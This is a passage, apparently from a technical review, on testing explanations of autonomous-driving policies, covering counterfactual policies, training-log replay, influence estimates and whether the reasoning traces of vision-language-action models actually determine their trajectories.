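where J(π) is the policy's expected return, R is the target, π₀ is the original policy and k sets how much staying close to it matters. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In a single state, it is the sum over all actions of

π₀(a) × ln(π₀(a) / π(a))

If the original policy chooses LEFT with probability 0.9 and SLOWER with probability 0.1, and the new one chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25 = 0.23. COUNTERPOL averages this over the states the policy visits.

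This distance favors small changes across many states over a large change in one state, although the large change is much more informative to an engineer. Moving 0.3 of probability from LEFT to SLOWER in one state adds 0.23 to the total, while moving 0.003 in each of 100 such states adds only about 0.005 in all. If both changes had the same effect on the return, the search would pick the second. Searches over images have a similar problem when they alter every pixel slightly instead of moving one car.

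The result may not be the smallest change either. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the KL term could keep the policy so close to the original, π₀, that it never reached the target return. They therefore replace π₀ with the current policy after every few gradient steps. This keeps each stage close to the one before but doesn't limit the total distance from the original policy. The method needed about 10 replacements to raise a pole-balancing policy's return from 236 to 250, and more than 800 to lower a return from 500 to 50.

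They also prove that when the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to trust-region optimisation, the family of training methods that includes PPO, so finding the best counterfactual policy amounts to training the original policy further.

The method reached its targets on five standard control tasks, none of which involves driving. Its output is another neural network, so someone still has to work out what changed. On a lunar landing task, the researchers did this by watching the policies run. The policy with a higher target descended more steadily and landed between the flags, while the one with a lower target dropped too fast and missed.

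Return is also an ambiguous target for a driving policy. In HighwayEnv, a policy can increase its return by driving faster or by crashing less, so an engineer who asks for a 10 per cent higher return could get either.

### Behaviour measures

Rachum and colleagues offer a more precise target with their behaviour measures. Formally, such a measure can be any function m that takes a policy and returns a number. The one for tailgating is

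m(π) = average of 1 − π(SLOWER | o) over observations o in D_close

where D_close is a fixed collection of observations in which the ego vehicle is close behind another car. If D_close holds three observations and the policy brakes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the tailgating score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The formula counts every action except braking as tailgating, even changing lanes. A policy that chooses LEFT with probability 0.9 and SLOWER with 0.05 would score 0.95, although it is about to overtake. Counting only IDLE and FASTER would fix this fault.

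A contrastive question becomes a difference between two probabilities. For "why LEFT rather than SLOWER?", the measure is

m(π) = π(LEFT | o) − π(SLOWER | o)

which is 0.85 for the same policy. The question is then why this number is high. A second form compares situations instead of actions. The probability of LEFT with a free left lane, minus its probability with a car there, shows how strongly the free lane affects the choice.

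These example measures depend only on the policy's action probabilities for a fixed set of observations, so they require no simulation, and one can calculate how a small change to any weight in the network would alter the score. However, someone has to choose the observations. A measure of overtaking that uses scenes 20 m behind another car will give a low score to a policy that overtakes at 10 m. Another policy might never reach the chosen scenes, so its actions there may be arbitrary. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, which a single probability cannot capture.

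Rachum and colleagues built one measure in HighJax to capture the collisions that became more common as their agent learned to speed up. They picked six observations from recorded drives, each taken at most two steps before a crash. Two crashes followed the action LEFT, two followed RIGHT and two followed FASTER. The measure is the average probability that the policy repeats the action that led to the crash. They tracked it during training.

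The paper describes how three existing explainability methods could be adapted but does not implement any of them. The first, COUNTERPOL, could aim for a lower collision score instead of a target return. With only six observations, though, the easiest way to lower the score might be to change the policy's response to those six scenes without changing its general driving. The second, SVERL-P, measures each input's contribution by comparing the policy's performance with and without it, in combination with every subset of the other inputs. The 25 entries in the HighJax observation have about 34 million subsets, and the paper puts the practical limit at around 20 inputs. Treating each vehicle's row as a single input would leave only 32 subsets. The third adaptation would trace a behaviour to training data.

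### Replaying the training log

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) explain a driving policy's decisions by its bad experiences in training. Their policy is a table with one Q-value for each state-action pair, and they log every update to it. Replaying the updates in order from the same initial table reproduces the policy exactly, so they can edit the log and calculate what the policy would have become.

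A bad experience is an update that involved a safety event. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode, and leaving the road carries a penalty of 100. Four minor hazards carry a penalty of 1 each: failing to yield to a pedestrian, putting a corner of the car into the oncoming lane, putting a corner off the road, and passing too close to an object.

The researchers compare three replays, which differ only in how they treat these updates. Suppose that going straight has a Q-value of 40, and that the car then leaves the road, earning 1 for progress and losing 100. With a step size of 0.1, and no future reward because the episode is over, the three replays give these values:

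| Replay | Treatment of bad experiences | New value of going straight |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | Applies them as logged | 40 + 0.1 × (−99 − 40) = 26.1 |
| NEUTRALIZE | Applies them without the penalty | 40 + 0.1 × (1 − 40) = 36.1 |
| SKIP | Leaves them out | 40 |

If braking has a value of 35, FULL brakes and the other two go straight. Removing only the penalty makes it possible to separate its effect from that of the event itself.

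The policy drives in CARLA. Every 0.2 seconds it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals, based on seven coarse measurements such as speed, position in the lane and distance to an object. It trained in six stages, each of which began with the table from the stage before, and a rule-based teacher supplied some of the driving. The final task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked car and a pedestrian. For each stage, the researchers replayed that stage's log and counted how many of 40 test starts ended at the goal:

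| Stage | Share of updates that are bad experiences | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked car | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, both edited policies failed every time. In three of the simpler stages, the bad experiences made almost no difference.

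In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than removing the experiences altogether. Without its penalty, a dangerous action still earns reward for progress, so the replay can make it look attractive. SKIP has a different weakness, because an action it never updates keeps its old value. Irfan and colleagues show this in a small grid world with a cliff, where stepping off the edge has a value of −109 under FULL. Under SKIP, that value stays at its initial zero, and the agent keeps falling off until time runs out.

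The comparison does not show how much of the effect comes from the content of the bad experiences, because the researchers did not test removing the same number of ordinary updates. On the full task, SKIP discards more than a fifth of all updates.

### Tracing one decision to episode 435

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues start from cases in which FULL reached the goal and an edited policy failed. From the failing policy's last ten decisions, which cover two seconds, they take the latest one at which FULL would have acted differently. FULL's action is the fact and the failing policy's action is the foil. After removing duplicates, they have 47 decisions to explain.

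For each one, they search for the smallest group of bad experiences that changes FULL's choice when they remove the group, or just its penalties, from the log and replay everything else. The search covers bad experiences in the same state and in the states that the fact and the foil lead to.

In their main example, FULL brakes and steers left near a junction, while the failing SKIP policy accelerates straight ahead and leaves the road. The search finds a single cause. In training episode 435, the car accelerated straight ahead in the same state and left the road, which lowered the value of that action from 41.65 to 32.53. The table shows how far the value of braking and steering left exceeds the value of accelerating straight ahead under each replay:

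| Replay | Lead of braking and steering left |
|---|---|
| Full log | 6.14 |
| Without the penalty in episode 435 | 0.48 |
| Without the whole experience | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the difference. The remaining 1.97 comes from the end of the episode and the small reward for progress. Without the penalty, the policy would still have chosen to brake, but by a narrow margin.

The accident in episode 435 tipped the policy's decision, but many other experiences had also shaped it. The drop from 41.65 to 32.53 after a penalty of 100 implies a step size of about 0.064, which the agent's formula reaches after roughly 100 updates of the same action in the same state.

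Irfan and colleagues ran three tests. The first, foil reproduction, checks whether the policy switches to the foil rather than to a third action. The policy switched to the foil in 46 of the 47 cases, and the median group size was one experience. In 29 of the 46, the group consisted of earlier attempts at the foil that had ended badly in the same state. In another 15, the bad experiences came from the state that the foil leads to.

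The second test is for specificity. Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision. This was expected because each update to a table changes one entry and can affect others only through later updates. In a more demanding check, removing ordinary experiences of the foil in the same state changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so the bad experiences only partly explain those six.

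The third test checks whether the explained decision affects the outcome of the drive. The failing policy drove up to that decision and then handed control to FULL, which reached the goal in 3 of 9 cases. In the other six, the handover came at most four steps before the car left the road. When the researchers first removed the explaining experiences from FULL's log, it failed in all nine cases. The difference is suggestive at best, with p = 0.25 in a paired significance test. The nine starts also came from the set that the researchers had used to decide when each training stage was complete.

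The policy itself limits these explanations. On the full task, the median gap between the two best Q-values was only 0.009, so removing a single experience can easily reverse a typical choice. The lead of 6.14 in the example is unusually large. In 5 of the 47 cases, training had never updated the value of the action that FULL chose, and 4 were exact ties broken by the order of the actions. Each stage was trained only once, so another run might yield different explanations.

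Replaying a fixed log also can't fully show what would have happened without a given event, because the later episodes in the log stay the same. An agent that had not left the road in episode 435 would have kept exploring, and might well have left it at the same place in episode 436. The main limitation is that the replay is exact and takes this little computation only for a table. Most driving policies are neural networks, in which every update changes weights that affect many states.

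### Estimating influence in neural networks

With a neural network, one could remove a record and train again, but every record would need its own training run. The HighwayEnv agent in Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A Snapshot of Influence*, learned from 204,800 records. Hu and colleagues estimate each record's influence from gradients instead. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it, and their method scores the records within one such round:

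influence of record i = sum over updates of ∇f · ∇Lᵢ

Here f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of SLOWER in a given state, and Lᵢ is the training objective for record i. Each gradient gives how strongly each weight affects f or Lᵢ. The score is positive if learning from the record changes the weights in a direction that makes SLOWER more likely.

They used this to study how the agent learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were ones where SLOWER had turned out better than expected or another action had turned out worse, regardless of traffic. Later, the most influential records came mostly from moments when the ego vehicle was close behind another car. Once the policy had nearly stopped changing, the scores were mostly noise. The early phase could not occur in a table like D'BEAST's, where braking in one state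 doesn't directly make braking more likely in another.

Rachum and colleagues suggest replacing f with a measure of behaviour, which would show which records contributed to tailgating in general. The rest of the calculation would stay the same, but they have not tried this.

A high score does not establish that a record caused the behavior. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because each record also affects what the agent does next and therefore what data it collects. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give an example of this effect in *RL-IF*. In a lunar landing task, some records that looked harmful within their own round turned out to be beneficial several rounds later.

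Liu and colleagues also compared influence scores with the results of removing groups of records and retraining for two rounds. On two simulated walking tasks, the rank correlations for gradient similarity were 0.06 and 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Their own method, which follows each record's effect through later updates, reached 0.19 and 0.22. Even their method therefore predicts the effect of removing records poorly, and neither task involved driving. Irfan and colleagues propose their exact replays as a reference for checking such estimates, which would at least test them on driving.

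Influence estimates have been more useful for choosing training data than for explaining decisions. *PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores demonstrations by their influence on large driving models that learn by imitation, not reinforcement learning. On a benchmark where human driving scores 90.3, DiffusionDrive scored 84.8 with real data alone and 85.5 with all the synthetic demonstrations added. Adding only the quarter with the highest influence scores raised the result to 88.3, compared with 85.7 for a random quarter. The rankings of demonstrations also differed markedly between three types of model, so a demonstration that helps one may not help another.

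These scores would explain a model's faults poorly. The formula gives a negative weight to test scenes in which the model drives worse than average, so a demonstration's score falls if it helps the model in those scenes. An engineer who wants to know which demonstrations caused a model to handle a junction badly would have to compute the influence on that junction separately.

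## Driving models that state their own reasons

Some newer driving models write their own reason for each manoeuvre. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and sometimes a route. It produces a short text, called the reasoning trace, and then a trajectory, a list of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. For the lane change, the trace might be "Change lane left because the car ahead is slow and the left lane is clear." In AXIS, a separate language model writes the explanation afterwards.

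Developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model and train it on recorded human driving paired with written reasons. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards accurate trajectories, and sometimes text that matches them. Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters, went through both stages. It writes a one-sentence reason and then plans 6.4 seconds of driving.

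### Testing whether the trace matters

If o is the observation, z the trace and a the trajectory, the model works in two steps:

π(z, a | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The second step has access to both the text and the images, so the network could compute the trajectory from the images alone. The trace would then have no effect on the trajectory, however sensible it sounded. One test is to keep the images fixed, replace the trace with "Slow down and stay behind the car ahead", and see whether the car still moves left. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, argues that evaluations should establish the causal link between trace and action in closed loop.

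Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the traces of four models. Because any rewording can shift the output slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. The table gives the effects in metres, with the raw shift from blanking the cameras for comparison. ORION drove a different set of scenes from the other three.

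| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision copied from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA react more when normal text is missing than when its meaning changes, while Alpamayo 1.5 reacts more when the meaning changes. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even its largest effect is only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since blanking the cameras hides the whole road, whereas changing the text from a nudge left to a nudge right should move the car only a metre or two. The distances also don't show whether the car moved in the direction given in the new text.

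*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the CARLA simulator to test whether inserting a reasoning trace changes driving in the direction the trace implies. On an empty road, inserting a trace about a pedestrian shortened the distance that Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 m, and a trace about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. When a trace about a car was inserted at every step of a drive, the vehicle had covered 20 m less after 5.9 seconds.

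In ORION, by contrast, a trace that had originally accompanied braking shortened the planned distance by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. ORION's text therefore affects the path, but not through its meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5 had not been trained on CARLA's images, which probably made it rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits. On one suburban route, it got stuck in all four trials while writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. With the accelerating trace inserted, it finished every trial. This suggests that the model got stuck because of the imaginary obstacles. If so, its traces accurately reflected the policy's reasons even though they described the road incorrectly.

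But other evidence suggests that a model's driving may not depend on the reasons it writes. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave traces that called for incompatible manoeuvres to Alpamayo 1.5, and its trajectory stayed the same. They tried this on only one scene, so the result shows that the text does not always affect the trajectory, but not how often it does. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing written reasoning from the training of driving models barely affected their planning scores, whereas removing information about the route and the car's own motion lowered them sharply. This shows that a model can learn to plan without the text but, as Manalu and colleagues point out, not that a model trained to write the text ignores it.

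### Agreement without influence

A trace and a trajectory can agree simply because both depend on the same images, so agreement does not show that the trace affected the driving. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, ORION scored higher than Alpamayo 1.5 on whether the car did what the text described in most situations near an obstacle or signal, even though the meaning of ORION's text had no effect. Manalu and colleagues found a similar split. AutoVLA ended up on the side that its trace named in 187 of 202 cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 in only 71 of 155.

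Editing the scene has the same problem. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a trace had cited, the new traces no longer mentioned it, but the new trajectories did not always match the new traces. Even when the trace and trajectory changed together, the edited image could have caused each change separately.

The figure of 71 out of 155 may make Alpamayo 1.5 look worse than it is. It depends on whether the trajectory ends to the left or right of the car's starting position, and on a right-hand bend, a car that nudges left within its lane still ends up to the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) labelled 150 of the model's traces and trajectories by hand and judged 50 traces unreliable, mostly because the images did not support the text. Only 16 of the 42 lane-change traces were reliable. Of the 100 reliable traces, 74 had a trajectory that carried out the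 stated manoeuvre. Two of those 74 trajectories were unsafe, compared with 7 of the 26 that did something else, so a mismatch is a useful warning, though it doesn't show whether the trace or the trajectory is wrong.

### Pinocchio: rewarding consistent traces

If traces and trajectories don't match, one could train the model until they do. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first examined whether ordinary reinforcement learning already improves the traces. An annotator compared an Alpamayo model's outputs before and after this training on 200 samples, judging whether the two traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the trace after training was better, but trajectories often improved even when the trace stayed the same or got worse.

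Foutter and colleagues conclude that the evidence linking reasoning quality to driving is inconclusive. A reasoning trace that stays the same after training is weak evidence that the model ignores it, because training could have made the model better at turning the same sentence into a path.

They then trained their own planner, whose trace has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a named action such as "lane keeping". A second model, Pinocchio, acts as a critic and makes five checks:

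1. Does the description fit the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the named action follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the named action?
5. Does the trajectory fit the justification?

Pinocchio was trained on 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of the examples contained deliberate contradictions. Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on held-out labels was 87 per cent.

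Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the planner's reward was

R = −(trajectory error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

where cᵢ is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to passing check i. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72, which costs as much as an extra 2.2 m of average trajectory error. For each scene, the planner produces several answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

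The planner trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. These are its results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini judging consistency:

| Training | Trajectory error (m) | Consistent overall | Description fits image | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
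| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio gave the most consistent traces but slightly reduced accuracy. Rewarding traces for matching expert reasoning worked better for scene descriptions, which Pinocchio also judges less accurately. Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also scored the results, so the planner may partly have learned to meet Gemini's criteria for consistency.

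To test unusual situations, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 of the German scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner's trajectory responded appropriately in 31.8 per cent of them, against 15.4 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. The strictest score also requires the trace to attribute the response to the hazard. On that score, the planner reached 7.6 per cent and Alpamayo 1.5 reached 4.6 per cent, or about five scenes against three, which the paper reports as a 1.6-fold improvement. The planner responded appropriately in about 21 scenes but gave the right reason in only about five of them.

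### True, or only coherent?

A planner can earn Pinocchio's reward either by basing its manoeuvre on the text or by choosing the manoeuvre from the images and generating text to match. The critic receives the same output in both cases, so it gives the same reward. Foutter and colleagues accept this, and describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful trace.

Under their definition, a trace is faithful only if overwriting it changes what the car does. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the planner must not be able to recover the original plan from the images. Taken literally, this is too strict. "Change lane left" does not specify how sharply to steer or how large the gap is, so a planner that ignored the images after writing those words would drive badly. It would be more sensible to require that the text determine which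 manoeuvre the car makes and leave the details to the images.

Rewarding agreement between text and action could still make the text more influential, because a model can earn the reward by following its text. Alpamayo 1.5 received reinforcement learning aimed at matching text to action, while the released version of Alpamayo-R1 did not. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted traces affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as strongly. But they note that it also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. A cleaner test would replace the traces in Foutter and colleagues' planner both before and after its training with Pinocchio, and compare how much its actions change.

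### Considering alternatives before acting

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can evaluate its own plan. The model first writes a timed list of actions, such as "keep speed" followed by "left lane change". It can then write what would happen if the car followed that plan, although no simulator checks this prediction. After that, it can revise the list and produce a trajectory.

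Peng and colleagues created training examples by looking for scenes where the model drove poorly with its own plan but better when they supplied the correct one. A larger language model then compared the faulty plan with the human driver's and wrote a critique. This training was supervised and used no reinforcement learning.

Their comparisons allow a partial test of whether the critiques matter. For each scene, the model produced six trajectories, which the researchers compared with the human driver's:

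| Version | Error of the best trajectory (m) | Average error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan but no critique | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| The same model with the correct plan supplied | 0.483 | 0.997 |
| Extra training on the difficult scenes, without critiques | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Critique model, free to choose when to write one | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Critique model, prevented from writing one | 0.790 | 1.489 |
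| Critique model, forced to write one every time | 0.932 | 2.114 |

Supplying the correct plan nearly halves the error, so the written plan strongly affects the trajectory. The critiques contribute much less. About two-thirds of the improvement in the best trajectory remains when the model cannot write a critique, and extra training on the same difficult scenes achieves almost as much. The model's average error is lower without critiques. When it could choose whether to write a critique, it wrote one in 15 per cent of scenes, mostly the harder ones.

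In *C-CoT*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge nine alternative plans before choosing one. Each plan sets one action (speed up, hold speed or slow down) for the first second and one for the next two seconds. This step raised the share of dangerous scenes that the model recognised from 78.0 to 81.9 per cent, but lowered the collision rate only from 3.69 to 3.52 per cent, a difference of about one collision in a validation set of roughly 500 examples.

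### What counterfactual text teaches a model

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, object that such models only predict what an action would lead to. They wanted to study the stronger, backward-looking question of whether an accident would have happened without its cause. They trained five vision-language models on videos of accidents and ordinary driving. Each model learned to report whether there was an accident and whether its own car was involved, describe the scene, write a counterfactual explanation, and choose Stop, Decelerate or Keep. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same format without the counterfactual explanation.

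They measured the decisions with pass@k, the share of cases in which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample had a 20 per cent chance of being right, pass@1 would be 20 per cent and pass@16 would be 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97 per cent. Pass@1 therefore reflects what a model usually chooses, and pass@16 what it is capable of choosing. These are the pass@1 results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which changed the most:

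| Correct decision | Without counterfactual text | With it | Without it, after GRPO | With it, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 21.7% | 45.7% | 17.9% | 41.9% |
| Decelerate | 38.2% | 36.7% | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Keep | 59.3% | 45.1% | 65.8% | 42.4% |

In all five models, training on counterfactual text made Stop decisions more accurate and Keep decisions less accurate. A model that had simply become more cautious would produce this pattern. On normal driving videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down 69 per cent of the time with counterfactual training and 25 per cent without it.

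The shift persisted after reinforcement learning, which Oh and Lee take as evidence that it is lasting. However, GRPO as they used it penalizes moving far from the starting model, so the training method itself partly preserves the shift.

Two further measurements are harder to interpret. Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

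Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If every token (a word or part of one) had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. Oh and Lee found that removing the counterfactual part from the correct answers raised the perplexity of the remaining text for models trained to write that part. They infer that the counterfactual text shapes the decision. But those models had always seen it during training, so its absence alone could make the rest less expected. Replacing it with a different explanation would be a better test.

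Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It stayed higher throughout reinforcement learning for the models that wrote counterfactual text, and Oh and Lee interpret this as a sign that these models explored more decisions. But entropy is calculated over individual tokens, so it could also be higher because an explanation can be worded in many ways.

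The most direct test masked parts of the video just before a collision. People changed their decisions most often when the object that caused the accident disappeared. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual training changed its decision in 52 per cent of cases when that object disappeared, 55 per cent when an irrelevant object did, and 52 per cent when the mask covered background. Without counterfactual training, all three rates were about 46 per cent. The training had not taught the model to pick out the cause. The high rates for background edits also suggest that the model's decisions were unstable. Running the unedited videos twice would show how often its decisions change without any edit.

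The caution also appeared in ordinary driving. On a separate dataset, Oh and Lee trained one model with counterfactual text and one without. Among scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, the model trained with counterfactual text did so in 5.6 per cent and the other model in 18.9 per cent. Most recorded trajectories in such datasets are nearly straight, so a model that rarely changes lanes can still have a low average error, and people can mistake its tendency not to overtake for better reasoning.

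## Testing whether an explanation is true of the policy

A driving model can output a sensible explanation for a manoeuvre that had a different cause, so the explanation has to be tested against the policy. An explanation has fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, if it is true of the policy it explains. Persuasiveness is a separate property, namely how convincing people find the explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, warn of explanations that are "plausible yet unfaithful", where "plausible" means convincing. This use of the word is awkward because, in work on counterfactual states, a plausible scene is one that could occur on a real road.

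An explanation can have any combination of these properties. "It moved left because the car ahead was slow" is persuasive, but it is false of a policy that drifts left whenever that lane is empty. An edit that puts one car on top of another could not happen on a road, but the policy may still respond to it. People's ratings of explanations do not measure fidelity. Xiong, Hu and colleagues point out in *XRL-Bench* that people tend to prefer simple explanations, so ratings can reward persuasiveness.

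### What validity proves

A counterfactual state is valid if the policy chooses the foil on that input. Querying the policy once is enough to check this, but it does not show which part of the edit changed the policy's choice.

Suppose an image generator explains why the ego vehicle moved left rather than braking. It adds a car in the left lane, but it also shifts the lane markings by a few pixels. The caption reads "It would have braked if there had been a car on the left." Here is how four invented policies might respond to the two changes:

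| Image | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT |
| Car only | SLOWER | LEFT | LEFT | SLOWER |
| Markings only | LEFT | SLOWER | LEFT | SLOWER |
| Both | SLOWER | SLOWER | SLOWER | SLOWER |

The finished edit is valid for all four policies, but the caption is wrong about policy B, which ignores the car and reacts to the markings. The caption is also incomplete for policy C, which brakes only when both the car and the markings change, and for policy D, which brakes when either changes. The policies differ only in the middle rows, and producing those rows requires editing the car and the markings separately.

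Adding the changes one at a time would make each look irrelevant to policy C, and undoing them one at a time from the finished edit would make each look irrelevant to policy D. Trying every combination avoids both mistakes and takes only 16 queries for three added cars and one shift in the markings. A perfect validity score like SAFE-RL's on the highway is compatible with any of the four columns, and so is an adversarial perturbation.

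Even for policy A, the test covers only one scene. If the added car is 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle, the policy might still ignore a car 5 m behind.

### Changing the claimed cause and a control

The most direct test of fidelity is to change the claimed cause, leave everything else alone, and measure how far the policy's output moves. A second change, which should not matter, serves as a control. If D is the distance between two planned paths, the comparison is

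D(plan without the claimed cause, original plan) against D(plan after the control change, original plan)

The first distance should be much larger than the second, but it was usually smaller when Yang and colleagues erased pedestrians and used artificial darkness as the control. They checked the control as well as the erasure, and a separate detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9 per cent of the darkened frames. Choosing a harmless control is difficult, though. Darkness is a good reason to slow down, so a cautious policy could do badly on this comparison.

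*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) used an early, simpler version of the test. It grouped the regions that a driving network attended to into blobs and checked whether each blob affected the network's output. On two sets of recorded drives, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs had no real effect. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) applies the same idea to whole drives. It removes each object in turn from a scene in CARLA, measures how the driving changes, and uses the result as a reference for judging attention weights. The planner it tests, PlanT 2.0, takes in a list of objects instead of an image, so removing one leaves no visual artefact.

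Some scores that look like fidelity tests assume that the explanation is accurate. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a driving policy's heat map falls outside regions that matter for driving, such as lanes and nearby vehicles. A high score is meant to show that the policy relies on the wrong things. But if the map is wrong, a sound policy can get a bad score.

### The warning from saliency maps

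In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that researchers rarely ran such tests. They collected 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 claims treated the maps' bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed what it had learned. The papers gave additional experimental evidence for only three claims.

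They then tested three claims of this kind on agents playing versions of Atari games whose internal state could be edited. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, saliency maps are bright around a tunnel through the wall. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the researchers shift the bricks sideways. Instead, its brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

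In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The interventions worsened the agent's results by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play, but not how.

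The last claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames, brightness was statistically significantly correlated with distance for only two of the five enemies, and both correlations were weak and had opposite signs. Moving the enemies closer or further away had no measurable effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments do not prove that the agent ignores tunnels or nearby enemies, since two of the three tests measured the maps rather than the agent's behavior. An agent could also have learned to aim at tunnels on only one side.

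They call an intervention "fat-hand" when it accidentally alters something else that matters, as the shifted lane markings do. They prefer to change the scene in a way that preserves its meaning, for instance by mirroring it. This needs care in driving because mirroring a HighwayEnv scene turns the rightmost lane into the leftmost, and the reward treats those lanes differently.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the policy

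Some explanations replace the policy with a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that people can read. The standard test counts how often the two choose the same action:

agreement = (test states on which both choose the same action) / (all test states)

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026) both use this measure on video games. The score depends on which states are tested. *ReShap* leaves out one type of surrogate for two games because the agent took the same action throughout its recorded play. A surrogate that always predicted that action would score 100 per cent on such a recording, even if the agent would act differently in other states.

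Driving has a milder form of this problem, because most of it is uneventful. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 states, of which 200 are near-collisions in which the policy brakes:

| States | Number | Surrogate agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 9,800 | 9,750 | 99.5% |
| Near-collisions | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The surrogate agrees with the policy 98 per cent of the time but gets three-quarters of the near-collisions wrong. An engineer reading its rules would think the policy doesn't brake in those cases, when in fact it does. It would be more dangerous if the surrogate braked and the policy didn't.

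One remedy is to report the rows separately. Another is to weight each state by how much the choice of action matters there. If a near-collision has a weight of 1 and an ordinary state has a weight of 0.01, agreement falls to

(50 × 1 + 9,750 × 0.01) / (200 × 1 + 9,800 × 0.01) = 147.5 / 298 = 49%

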